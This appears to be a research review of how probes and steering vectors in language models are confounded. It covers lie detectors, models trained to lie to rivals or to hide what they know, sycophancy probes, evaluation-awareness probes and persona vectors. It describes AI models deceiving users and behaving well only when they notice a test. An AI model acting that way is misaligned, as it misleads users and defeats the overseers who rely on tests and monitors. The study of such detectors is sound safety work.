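The three tests also don't fully explain the failures under the shared persona prompt. On Llama, the DolusChat probe had the worst compliance score but kept an AUROC of 0.901 with the personas. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three tests almost perfectly, but its AUROC with the personas was 0.171. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other confounds remain. Staying in character may be one of them, since the compliance test covers only brackets and Nora's prompt explicitly lets the model disagree with her.

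### Training on true answers that disobey

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in both affirmative and negated forms. They also added a new set of questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, they told the model in the system prompt to always answer "No", then asked in the user turn whether oxygen has the symbol O. They prefilled both "Yes" and "No" and labelled "Yes" as honest. Between the two words, the model assigns more than 99% of the probability to the false one, so in these examples truth conflicts with both obedience and likelihood.

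The probe is an ordinary logistic regression on the token that ends the assistant's turn. Its perfect scores on Llama's confound tests are weak evidence that it generalizes, because its training data contains the same kinds of conflict. The persona results are stronger evidence, since the probe's training data contains no personas.

The researchers also measured how much each change contributed on Llama. Moving the plain-statement probe from the last token of the statement to the end of the turn raised its score under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Adding the chat format lowered it slightly to 0.885, and adding the disobedient answers raised it to 0.975. Most of the improvement on personas therefore came from reading a different token. On the compliance test, only the disobedient answers made a large difference, raising the score from 0.105 to 1.000.

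The researchers supplied every answer in this training set, but the probe still scored between 0.945 and 0.980 on the models' own answers, so training on prefilled text didn't prevent it from working on-policy. It did worst on fictional characters. When Gemma 3 played the *Harry Potter* wizard, for example, the probe's AUROC under the shared prompt was 0.693. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world.

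### A truth probe trained only where the model tells the truth

Jayabahu's game can separate truth from the expected answer without any response text. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also assigns a different random letter to each value, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, so its output can't depend on who wrote the answer.

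With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so training only on allies confounds them perfectly, like honesty and authorship in the worked example. With rivals, the two are opposites, so the same probe's scores for detecting them must add up to 1:

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on allies scored an average of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

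The random letters can't solve this problem on their own, because the probe trained on allies failed even with them. They separate the expected answer from the letter that expresses it, which rules out some explanations of the second probe's success. But that probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare the probes with equal amounts of training data, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

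A probe trained on allies can also follow the truth. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, such probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. Ordinary validation doesn't distinguish probes that follow the truth from those that don't. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording's allies and a probe from a reference wording both classified new ally prompts perfectly, but on the same rival prompts the first probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

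Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probes might be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with a bit the model had to work out by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe trained on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in later layers, so it wasn't simply reading a copied token. However, no model lied reliably in this version of the test. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which a developer may not have if no one has caught the model lying.

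### Sarcasm, recital and translation

A deception detector should also not flag a model that says something false without trying to fool anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one trained on instructed pairs and the other on role-play scenarios. In the tests, the model completes a fact sarcastically, plays a game called "Wrong Answers Only", takes the role of an actor reciting a student's false excuse, or translates or paraphrases a lie from a story. Gupta and colleagues label all these responses honest.

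Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in the sarcasm, wrong-answer and recital tests, but fewer than 36% of the translations and paraphrases. On responses from a "medieval peasant" with outdated beliefs, the role-play probe flagged 96% and the instructed-pair probe flagged 4%.

The low false-alarm rates for translation may not mean that the probes detected the purpose of the text. In the published examples, the model adds comments such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response". The probe's score averages over all tokens, so these comments could dilute the signal from the lie. An "alien" persona also produced few false alarms, but in the example given, the model correctly names Russia as the largest country. The recital result is harder to explain away, because the probes flag the same line both in the original scenario, where it is a lie, and in the rehearsal, where it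 is harmless.

### Is a role-played falsehood a lie?

These tests rely on conflicting definitions of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. By that definition, the false answers in "Wrong Answers Only" are lies, and a probe that flags them is right. Gupta and colleagues require an intention to deceive, so they count the same result as a false alarm.

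| Output | Contradicts the default assistant's belief? | Contradicts the character's belief? | Meant to mislead the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat-earther persona says the Earth is flat | Yes | No | Unclear |
| A researcher prefills "The Earth is a globe" under the flat-earther prompt | No | Yes | No |
| The model gives a joke answer in "Wrong Answers Only" | Yes | It plays no character | No |
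| The model recites an actor's false excuse | The assistant has no belief about it | Yes | No |

A probe that tracks the flat-earther's beliefs is therefore wrong only if it is judged against the assistant's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues chose that standard for safety reasons, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model playing a role may not be deceiving anyone, just as an actor doesn't deceive an audience that knows it is watching a play. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret-service agent who should hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction.

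A prompt might also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it usually still claimed to be Qwen after they told it to stop role-playing. After the MASK prompts, the same instruction nearly always made it say it was Gemini again. A Gemini model that says it is Qwen might therefore be sincere. Smith and colleagues add that trying to detect statements the model knows are false, instead of deception, doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers still have to establish what the model believes in that context.

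In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to measure this with truth probes. They gave models historical personas such as Darwin and scored false statements that the person would have believed. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a persona's answers raised the scores of these statements by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the person would also have accepted scored 0.86. When challenged on one of the false claims, the fine-tuned model defended it 14% of the time.

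The persona still had some effect. False statements it would have endorsed scored better, relative to the original model, than those it would have rejected on the same topics. Von Klinski and colleagues object that the statements appeared in the user's turn, so the model might never have said them itself. Moving them to the assistant's turn changed the results little, but the text was still off-policy. On this evidence, role-play mostly leaves the assistant's knowledge in place, so the assistant knows the flat-earther's answer is false, but this doesn't show that it intends to mislead.

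Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false at the time, whether or not it intends to deceive. To avoid the ambiguity of role-play, they trained 13 models to hide something and kept only responses whose written reasoning showed that the model knew the truth. Some of these models assume that the user is a woman and use feminine grammar in translations, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked.

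The detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the instructed-pair probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Did-You-Lie. Badly placed thresholds caused part of the drop, since the AUROCs fell less, from 0.91 and 0.87 to 0.75 for both. When a system prompt rather than training produced the gender behaviour, the instructed-pair probe was still near chance, while Did-You-Lie reached 0.85. Fine-tuning is therefore a likely cause of Did-You-Lie's decline, but the instructed-pair probe did poorly on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning.

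## Do probes read format and wording instead of meaning?

Von Klinski and colleagues misled most lie detectors on Llama using only a rule about brackets. Layout and wording can confound probes for other concepts too. Much of the evidence concerns evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers want to detect this because test results are misleading if a model behaves well only when it notices a test. A common method compares activations on benchmark questions with activations on messages people sent to a chatbot, but the questions and messages also differ in layout, vocabulary, length and author.

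### Crossing context with format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates two of these differences, context and format. Context is whether a prompt comes from a test or from a user who wants help. Format is whether the prompt follows a rigid template, such as multiple choice, or is free text. Devbunova collected prompts for all four combinations and trained logistic regression probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

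The table shows the share of each group that each of two probes labelled as tests. The ordinary probe learned only from benchmark-format tests and free-text user requests, as in earlier studies. The crossed probe learned from all four groups.

| Prompts | Source | Ordinary probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which contain exam-style questions and maths problems | 98.8% | 98.5% |
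| Tests in free text | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in free text | First messages of ShareGPT chats | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | DeepSeek-V3's rewrites of the ShareGPT messages | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Neither length nor tone explains the ordinary probe's mistakes. The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the raw user requests 113, so to control for length, Devbunova divided the benchmark prompts into 30 length bands and drew the same number of user requests from each band. When DeepSeek rewrote user requests in an academic style but left them as free text, the probe labelled almost none as tests. Some of the early benchmark-format rewrites contained answers, and removing these raised the share that the probe labelled as tests from 55–70% to about 94%.

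Some of these labels may not have been mistakes. Ordinary users rarely send a chatbot a question with four lettered options, so a model could sensibly guess that such a question was a test. The guess would be correct, since DeepSeek wrote those prompts for an experiment. Devbunova's labels record where a request originally came from, which may not be what a model could or should infer from it. The results still show that the ordinary probe relies on the template, because the same requests got the opposite label once they were in benchmark format.

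### Does the crossed probe recognize context or datasets?

Devbunova takes the crossed probe's low error rate as a sign that it learned the context once format no longer predicted the label. However, the source dataset is still a confound, because each dataset has only one label. Every prompt that began as a ShareGPT message is a user request, and every prompt from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual is a test. The fifth of the prompts that Devbunova held back for testing came from the same four groups, so a probe that had learned to recognize ShareGPT topics would do just as well as one that had learned to recognize tests.

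The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely. The opening line of a conversation may contain no sign that it belongs to a test, and Devbunova describes these lines as only an approximation of a conversational evaluation. They are also shorter than the other prompts, because only the two groups used to train the ordinary probe were matched for length. Among the prompts in benchmark format, DeepSeek wrote all the user requests and none of the tests, so the two groups also differ in author.

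A stricter evaluation would hold out whole datasets, for example by testing the crossed probe on a new dialogue benchmark and a new collection of chats. Laubrock took a similar precaution with authorship probes, keeping each group of related source texts entirely in either the training or the test data.

The crossed prompts are still useful for exposing reliance on format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used them to test open-weight models' answers about whether a prompt comes from a test. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on an ordinary set of chats to 0.508 on the crossed prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both models usually classified tests in benchmark format correctly, but they also classified nearly all the user requests in that format as tests. The best of the models reached only 0.622 on the crossed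 prompts. So format misleads the models' own judgments as well as probes, and a probe that follows format might accurately detect what the model treats as a test.

Nayan and colleagues also report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance. The information the probes used evidently survived the rewriting, but it could have been about the context or about some difference in wording that also survived.

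### Thirty-six framings around the same tasks

Using identical tasks on both sides of the contrast removes the dataset confound from the direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six introductions telling the model that it was being evaluated and six telling it that it was in ordinary use. The task text after each introduction was byte-for-byte identical. Noël paired every evaluation introduction with every deployment introduction, which gave 36 pairs, and computed the difference in means for each pair in ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

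These directions depended strongly on the choice of framing, which would not be expected if they represented evaluation awareness and little else. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Reading only the last token, instead of averaging over the whole prompt, gave similar values of 0.98 and 0.35.

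The algebra from earlier in the report applies here with framings in place of authors. For evaluation framing i and deployment framing j, the direction is roughly

v_ij = c + e_i − d_j

where c is common to all the pairs and the other terms are specific to each framing. Noël found that the common part accounts for 27.3% of the variance in the directions, the evaluation framing for 39.9% and the deployment framing for 31.5%. By these figures, two directions with no framing in common would have a cosine of about 0.27. The average of 0.37 is higher because some pairs share one of their framings.

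Even c may contain more than evaluation awareness. The three deployment framings that Noël prints in full all tell the model that nobody is grading or scoring it, so they share vocabulary as well as meaning. Adding tasks wouldn't fix this, since the direction from a single task already has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from the full set.

### How the framing changes the conclusion about model size

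Two earlier studies, by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek, had conflicting results on whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël showed that the choice of framing alone can produce either result. The score in these studies is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, so 0 means no separation and 0.5 means perfect separation. The data consists of 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests.

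The table gives Noël's scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three rows use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial that human supervisors are watching. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
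| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. A correlation over four models is fragile, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. But the trends weren't just noise from the choice of test prompts. When Noël split the 400 prompts in half and calculated each framing pair's trend on each half, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or an estimated 0.87 for the full set. The correlations also ranged from clearly negative to nearly +1 in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

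Noël then divided the variance in the scores among its sources. Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8%. A much larger part came from the interaction between model and framing, which means that different framings rank the models in different orders. The reliability of a comparison between models depends on the number of framings k and the number of blocks of test prompts n:

reliability = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×framing / k + σ²_model×prompt / n + σ²_residual / (k·n))

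A value of 1 means that a repeat of the study with new framings and prompts would rank the models the same way. With one framing and one sample of prompts, the value was 0.018. An unlimited number of test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because the framing term would remain. An unlimited number of framings would raise it to 0.54. These estimates are based on four models, and for the single-framing design they range from 0.012 to 0.263 across model families. All are far below the conventional standard of 0.8. Noël estimates that reaching 0.8 would take at least nine framings, and then only if the models really differ as much as their published scores do.

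Details that published descriptions leave out mattered even more. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the same description but differed in which layers they searched, whether they dropped blank tokens, and how they encoded line breaks. When the analysis included these versions, the differences among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. During the project, a change in line-break encoding reversed the sign of a main result.

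### What a direction without content scores

A score above chance normally suggests that a direction has picked up something about the concept. Noël measured what a direction scores when it has no consistent meaning, using Manek's contrast set of 204 questions, each paired with two opposite answers. The direction is the average difference between the activations for the two answers. Before averaging, Noël randomly chose whether to reverse each difference. This kept the questions, model and method the same but removed any consistent link to the answer.

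These content-free directions scored between 70% and 116% of Manek's published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt layout and 0.203 with the other. Manek's code contains both layouts but doesn't record which one produced the published results. One of the four models beat its content-free score by at least two standard deviations under one layout, and two different models did so under the other.

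A meaningless direction can do this well because the test and deployment prompts in SAD differ in so many ways. If δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ is the covariance within a class, then for a random direction

D² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

where D is the separation between the classes in standard deviations and tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. As in the earlier worked example, the AUROC is Φ(D/√2). If the classes differed along only one of several thousand dimensions, a random direction would almost always miss the difference. In Noël's data, the ratio was 100 to 1,000 times larger than in that case. The formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599. Choosing the best layer, and counting scores below 0.5 as successes too, raises the result further.

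The words in the prompts are enough to separate tests from real requests. A classifier that used counts of 725 words reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. It associated "choice" and "choices" with tests, and "write" and "message" with real requests. Noël doesn't conclude that the word classifier is better than the probes, because only the classifier was trained on labelled SAD prompts. But a probe that responds to multiple-choice layout could score well on this data without detecting evaluation awareness.

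Similar problems can arise even when the contrast pairs are very closely matched. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In all six models they tested, the direction from the best layer separated real chats from prompts in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions did worse, so the separation depends at least partly on the direction used. But real chats differ from MASK prompts in many ways besides whether the model is being tested, and matching the training pairs doesn't remove those differences from the test data.

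Heidari and colleagues also found that models were hardly more likely to mention being tested on prompts that the probe scored as more test-like. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four it was no stronger than for a random direction. Steering towards the evaluation side did make the models they steered mention tests more often, but we would expect that from a direction built on the contrast between "user" and "evaluator", whether or not the models normally use it to recognize a test.

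### Do larger models look past the format?

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, argue that small models recognize tests by their format, while larger ones also reason about a prompt's purpose. They asked six models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters to decide whether a text came from a benchmark or from real use, and to explain their reasoning step by step. They then used Llama-3.3-70B to sort the explanations into categories.

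| Model | Format or artificial-looking details | Reasoning about purpose | Recalling a known benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 19.5% | 17.5% |

This table contains no probe scores, so Noël's main objection doesn't apply to it. The larger models gave more varied reasons, but nearly half of the apparent shift towards context in the two largest consists of recalling a benchmark, which is a different skill from working out that someone is running a test. Singh and Chaudhary also acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

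These prompts can't show whether a model judges by format or by context, because the two go together throughout the set. Half the prompts came from SAD, where Noël's word counts nearly separate the classes, and the other half compared GSM8K maths problems with real chats. A large model could therefore mention a prompt's purpose and still decide by its layout. Nayan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on Devbunova's crossed prompts, where format and context vary independently, and found that both models still judged by format. According to Singh and Chaudhary, the shift has already begun at this size.

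Singh and Chaudhary also had another model edit prompts to make them look less like tests. This changed the verdict for 54% of prompts on average in the three smallest models and 42.5% in the three largest, which fits their claim. But they also told the editing model to add realistic names and a real-world setting, so the edits changed the context as well as the format.

Their evidence from activations is weaker. They also used 204 questions with opposite answers and SAD as test data, a design much like the one on which Noël found that a content-free direction did nearly as well. In the examples they print, the positive answer is always "Yes", so the direction may partly represent agreement. In Gemma 3, the peak AUROC rose with model size from 0.61 to 0.75 to 0.79, but the 0.79 comes from layer 16, and the score at layer 17 was 0.46. The study therefore supports a claim about how the reasons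 models give change as they get larger, but it doesn't establish that their internal representation of being tested shifts from format to context.

### How much can a text-only classifier recover?

Other researchers have also compared their probes with a text-only classifier, as Laubrock did for authorship. A common choice is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts of the words and short phrases in a text, with less weight given to those that appear in many texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts as evidence only the amount by which a probe beats the strongest baseline, and its baselines include features such as question length and whether the question mentions a year.

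Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, made the comparison for sycophancy. In their data, a user disputes the model's position on a matter of fact or opinion with a phrase such as "No, that's not right", and the model either keeps its position or gives in. The target models wrote these replies themselves, and the researchers balanced the two classes by length. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tests probes for ten emotions, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) covers sentiment, toxicity and attempts to get around safety training.

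Two other studies used targets that are harder to infer from individual words. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, predicted what a model would need to answer a request: outside information, further processing, or an action that changes something in the world. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, used the activations of safety classifiers to find unsafe content that the classifiers had missed.

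| Study | Target | Measure | Activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in on facts, Gemma 3 12B | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in on opinions, Gemma 3 12B | AUROC | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in on facts, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in on opinions, Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.84 |
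| *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* | Sentiment | AUROC | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| *From Encoding to Generation* | Ten emotions | Accuracy | 63.6% | 54.6% |
| Choo and colleagues | All three needs, ordinary requests | Accuracy | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3–86.0% |
| Choo and colleagues | All three needs, misleading requests | Accuracy | 58.2–62.3% | 35.9–38.6% |
| Sandoval and Topcu | Unsafe content a classifier missed | Share caught | 29–81% | 7–56% |

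For sycophancy, the gaps range from 0.01 to 0.08. The probes' test sets had only about 100 examples each, so the smallest gaps may be noise. On-policy data therefore doesn't stop a probe from relying on wording. But wording is part of the concept of sycophancy. A model that gives in tends to write something like "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", and a probe that detects such phrases detects sycophancy in the text. It may not detect a model that is about to give in or does so in unusual words.

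A high text-only score can mean that the wording expresses the concept or is a confound. Looking at the most heavily weighted words helps to tell which. "You're right" is a plausible sign of sycophancy, whereas "choice" in Noël's data reflects only the format of the test. For toxicity and jailbreaks, where TF-IDF scored between 0.90 and 0.98 in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, slurs and other telltale phrases account for much of the score.

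The text baseline is also relevant to Baez and colleagues' main finding. Probes trained on one kind of sycophancy worked well on the other in Gemma (AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91) but poorly in Llama (0.61 and 0.70). Baez and colleagues conclude that Llama represents the two kinds more separately. The poor transfer might instead occur because Llama uses different phrases to give in on facts and on opinions. Training a text classifier on one kind and testing it on the other would show whether wording alone can produce the same drop.

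Choo and colleagues' misleading requests are better evidence that activations contain more than surface cues. One request mentions a report titled "Current Stock", gives the number of cables it lists, and asks for that number. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the answer is already in the request. Probes on four models did much better on such requests than classifiers based on words, character sequences or sentence embeddings (vectors that a separate language model computes for a whole text). The probes' accuracy still fell by at least 30 percentage points, so they also relied partly on surface cues.

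In Sandoval and Topcu's study, predictions from activations beat predictions from word counts by at least 21.6 percentage points on every combination of classifier and dataset. A safety classifier probably catches most content with obviously dangerous words, so word counts help least on the cases it misses. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers didn't tune the text classifier's regularization, which limits how closely it fits the training data.

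Comparing a probe with a text baseline is not very informative unless the baseline has enough labelled examples and access to the same text as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF scored 0.904 for toxicity with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes for a model's decision to intervene beat TF-IDF only modestly before the model reasons and by much more afterwards. But the TF-IDF classifier was given only the prompt, and the model's written reasoning may state the decision in plain words.

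Even if a probe beats a fair baseline by a wide margin, it may not be reading the target model's own state. An observer model like those in Rathmayr and colleagues' study is a stronger baseline than TF-IDF, because it also picks up word order and meaning.

### What machine-written text gives away

When people wrote one side of a contrast and a model wrote the other, a classifier can separate the two using simple surface features. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of human and machine-written scientific texts. They trained a logistic regression on 27 features that ignore which words a text contains, such as average word length, sentence length and the rate of each punctuation mark. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997.

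In three collections of research abstracts, most of the signal separating human from machine-written text came from how the data was assembled. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files and had a median line length of 76 characters, while the machine-written ones came straight from the models and had a median of about 480. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine-written ones. In one of these two, four features (the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes) separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.996.

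Standardizing the spaces, quotation marks and dashes lowered the F1 score on the three collections from between 0.95 and 1.00 to about 0.75. A TF-IDF classifier was unaffected and scored about 0.9, so the author could still be identified from vocabulary. Other collections had almost no formatting differences to remove, but their machine-written abstracts differed from the human ones in average word length, and TF-IDF separated the classes almost perfectly. Researchers can clean up line breaks automatically, but they would have to rewrite the text to remove differences in word length.

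Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested whether published detectors use these cues. They gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks and punctuation of human ones without changing any words. After subtracting the effect of a similar edit in the machine style, they found that this reversed 42% to 58% of one widely used detector's correct decisions. (The paper's abstract gives 20% to 27%, which matches the average fall in the detector's score.) In another collection, line breaks were more common in the machine-written texts, and the effect was in the opposite direction. A direction that relies on line breaks learned from one dataset could therefore rank texts backwards in another, as Laubrock's authorship probes did when the genre changed.

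A model can use a formatting cue only if its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, preserves that cue. Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned two language models as detectors. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, and RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 on the three collections of abstracts. On the collections with clean formatting, it scored 0.333, the score a detector gets by giving every text the same label. DeBERTa's tokenizer discards line breaks and repeated spaces, and DeBERTa scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the same abstracts. The same contrast data can therefore contain a formatting confound for one target model and not for another. Researchers can check for this by tokenizing the texts before and after standardizing the formatting, since identical tokens produce identical activations.

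## Does a steering vector work worse when its examples were written by someone else?

A steering vector that has picked up an author's punctuation may still work, or it may change the model's style along with its behaviour, whereas a probe with the same fault gives wrong readings. No published steering experiment seems to change only the author of the example responses, so the evidence comes from studies that change something else as well. These studies suggest that another writer's text can produce an effective vector if that writer supplied both sides of the contrast. When the two sides have different sources, the difference between sources is itself a direction, and steering along it can change the probabilities the model assigns to text.

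### The persona-vector recipe

Many recent steering studies get their on-policy examples from a recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. It produces vectors for character traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Later studies use the same steps with small variations:

1. A strong language model reads a description of the trait and writes the materials. For Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, these were five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. Half the questions are for building the vector and half for testing it.
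2. The target model answers the 20 building questions under every prompt, which gives 100 combinations of prompt and question on each side.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a positive example needs a trait score of at least 50, a negative one needs a score below 50, and both need at least 50 for coherence.
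4. The researchers average the target model's activations over the tokens of each remaining answer, then over the answers on each side, and subtract. This gives one vector per layer.
5. They choose a layer. Feng and colleagues took the one where steering worked best, while *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through the model.

The target model writes both sides of the contrast in answer to the same questions, so the source effect from the earlier algebra cancels. There is also no interaction term for foreign text, because neither side contains text that the model didn't write.

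### The instruction and the judge

The system prompt is still in the context when the model's activations are recorded, and every token of the answer can draw on it. If u is the average effect of being told to show the trait instead of being told to suppress it, the vector is roughly

v = c + u + differences in wording

Using five versions of the instruction averages out some of what is peculiar to each version, but not what all five have in common.

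Like Luikham's vector from instructed lies, u may help with steering, but it misleads a researcher who wants to know how the model represents a trait when no one has asked for it.

Deleting the system prompt before reading the answers would remove u but make the answers off-policy. If a model never shows a trait unprompted, researchers can't get positive examples that are both on-policy and free of instructions.

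When a behaviour varies without special instructions, researchers can sort the model's ordinary outputs instead. Chen, Vyas and colleagues did this for correctness by sampling several solutions to each training problem, having an automatic checker mark them right or wrong, and subtracting the average activation on wrong solutions from the average on right ones. This method needs no second author or opposed instructions. But they pooled all the problems, and easy problems supply more of the right solutions, so the vector may partly encode difficulty. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem would avoid this.

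*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also avoids opposed instructions in the prompts. It uses one set of neutral prompts and contrasts responses that fit an unsafe persona with responses that don't. The responses and activations come from one model, and the resulting vector steers another.

The judge can also distort the vector. Suppose half of a model's malicious answers are openly threatening and half are quietly manipulative, and the judge passes 90% of the first kind but only 30% of the second. Threats then make up 75% of the remaining examples, so the vector reflects threats more than manipulation.

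In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) checked the answers used to build their "evil" vectors for a psychologist's four kinds of evil: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, attacks after a challenge to one's ego, and harm justified by ideals. The last two were rare throughout training, which the researchers attribute partly to their prompts. A vector labeled "evil" may therefore represent only the kinds of evil that the prompts bring out and the judge recognizes.

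Researchers often use the same judge to score the steered model, so a vector that captures the judge's idea of a trait will score well. Feng and colleagues rescored their steered answers with models from two other companies, and the scores barely changed. For the strongest steering towards inventiveness, the three judges' scores were 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8. These results are therefore unlikely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but all three judges could share a stereotype of inventive writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their judge's scores agreed closely with human ratings.

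### Changing who writes the prompts

Feng and colleagues tested whether the vector depends on which model writes the system prompts. They steered Llama 3 8B, which also wrote the answers, and measured the result on PersonalityBench, a test of how well a model expresses a requested personality.

| Model that wrote the prompts | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 9.28 |
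| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5, 1 billion parameters | 8.93 |

They conclude that the method doesn't depend on a single strong model. All four vectors beat prompting Llama to take on the personality, which scored 8.39. But the advantage over prompting fell by more than half, from 1.21 points with Claude's prompts to 0.54 with the smallest model's, probably because small models write less effective prompts. Llama wrote the answers in every case, so the experiment tests the quality of the instructions, not the effect of using answers written by another model.

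*Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) comes slightly closer to an author swap. In its method, one model extracts attributes, and steering vectors built from those attributes steer a model to tailor explanations to particular groups. Qwen normally does both jobs. When Llama or Ministral extracted the attributes instead, Qwen's vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.85 with the originals. The paper infers that Qwen steers well for reasons other than having extracted the attributes itself. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't steer with the new vectors, which were up to 32 degrees from the originals, so it doesn't show whether they work as well.

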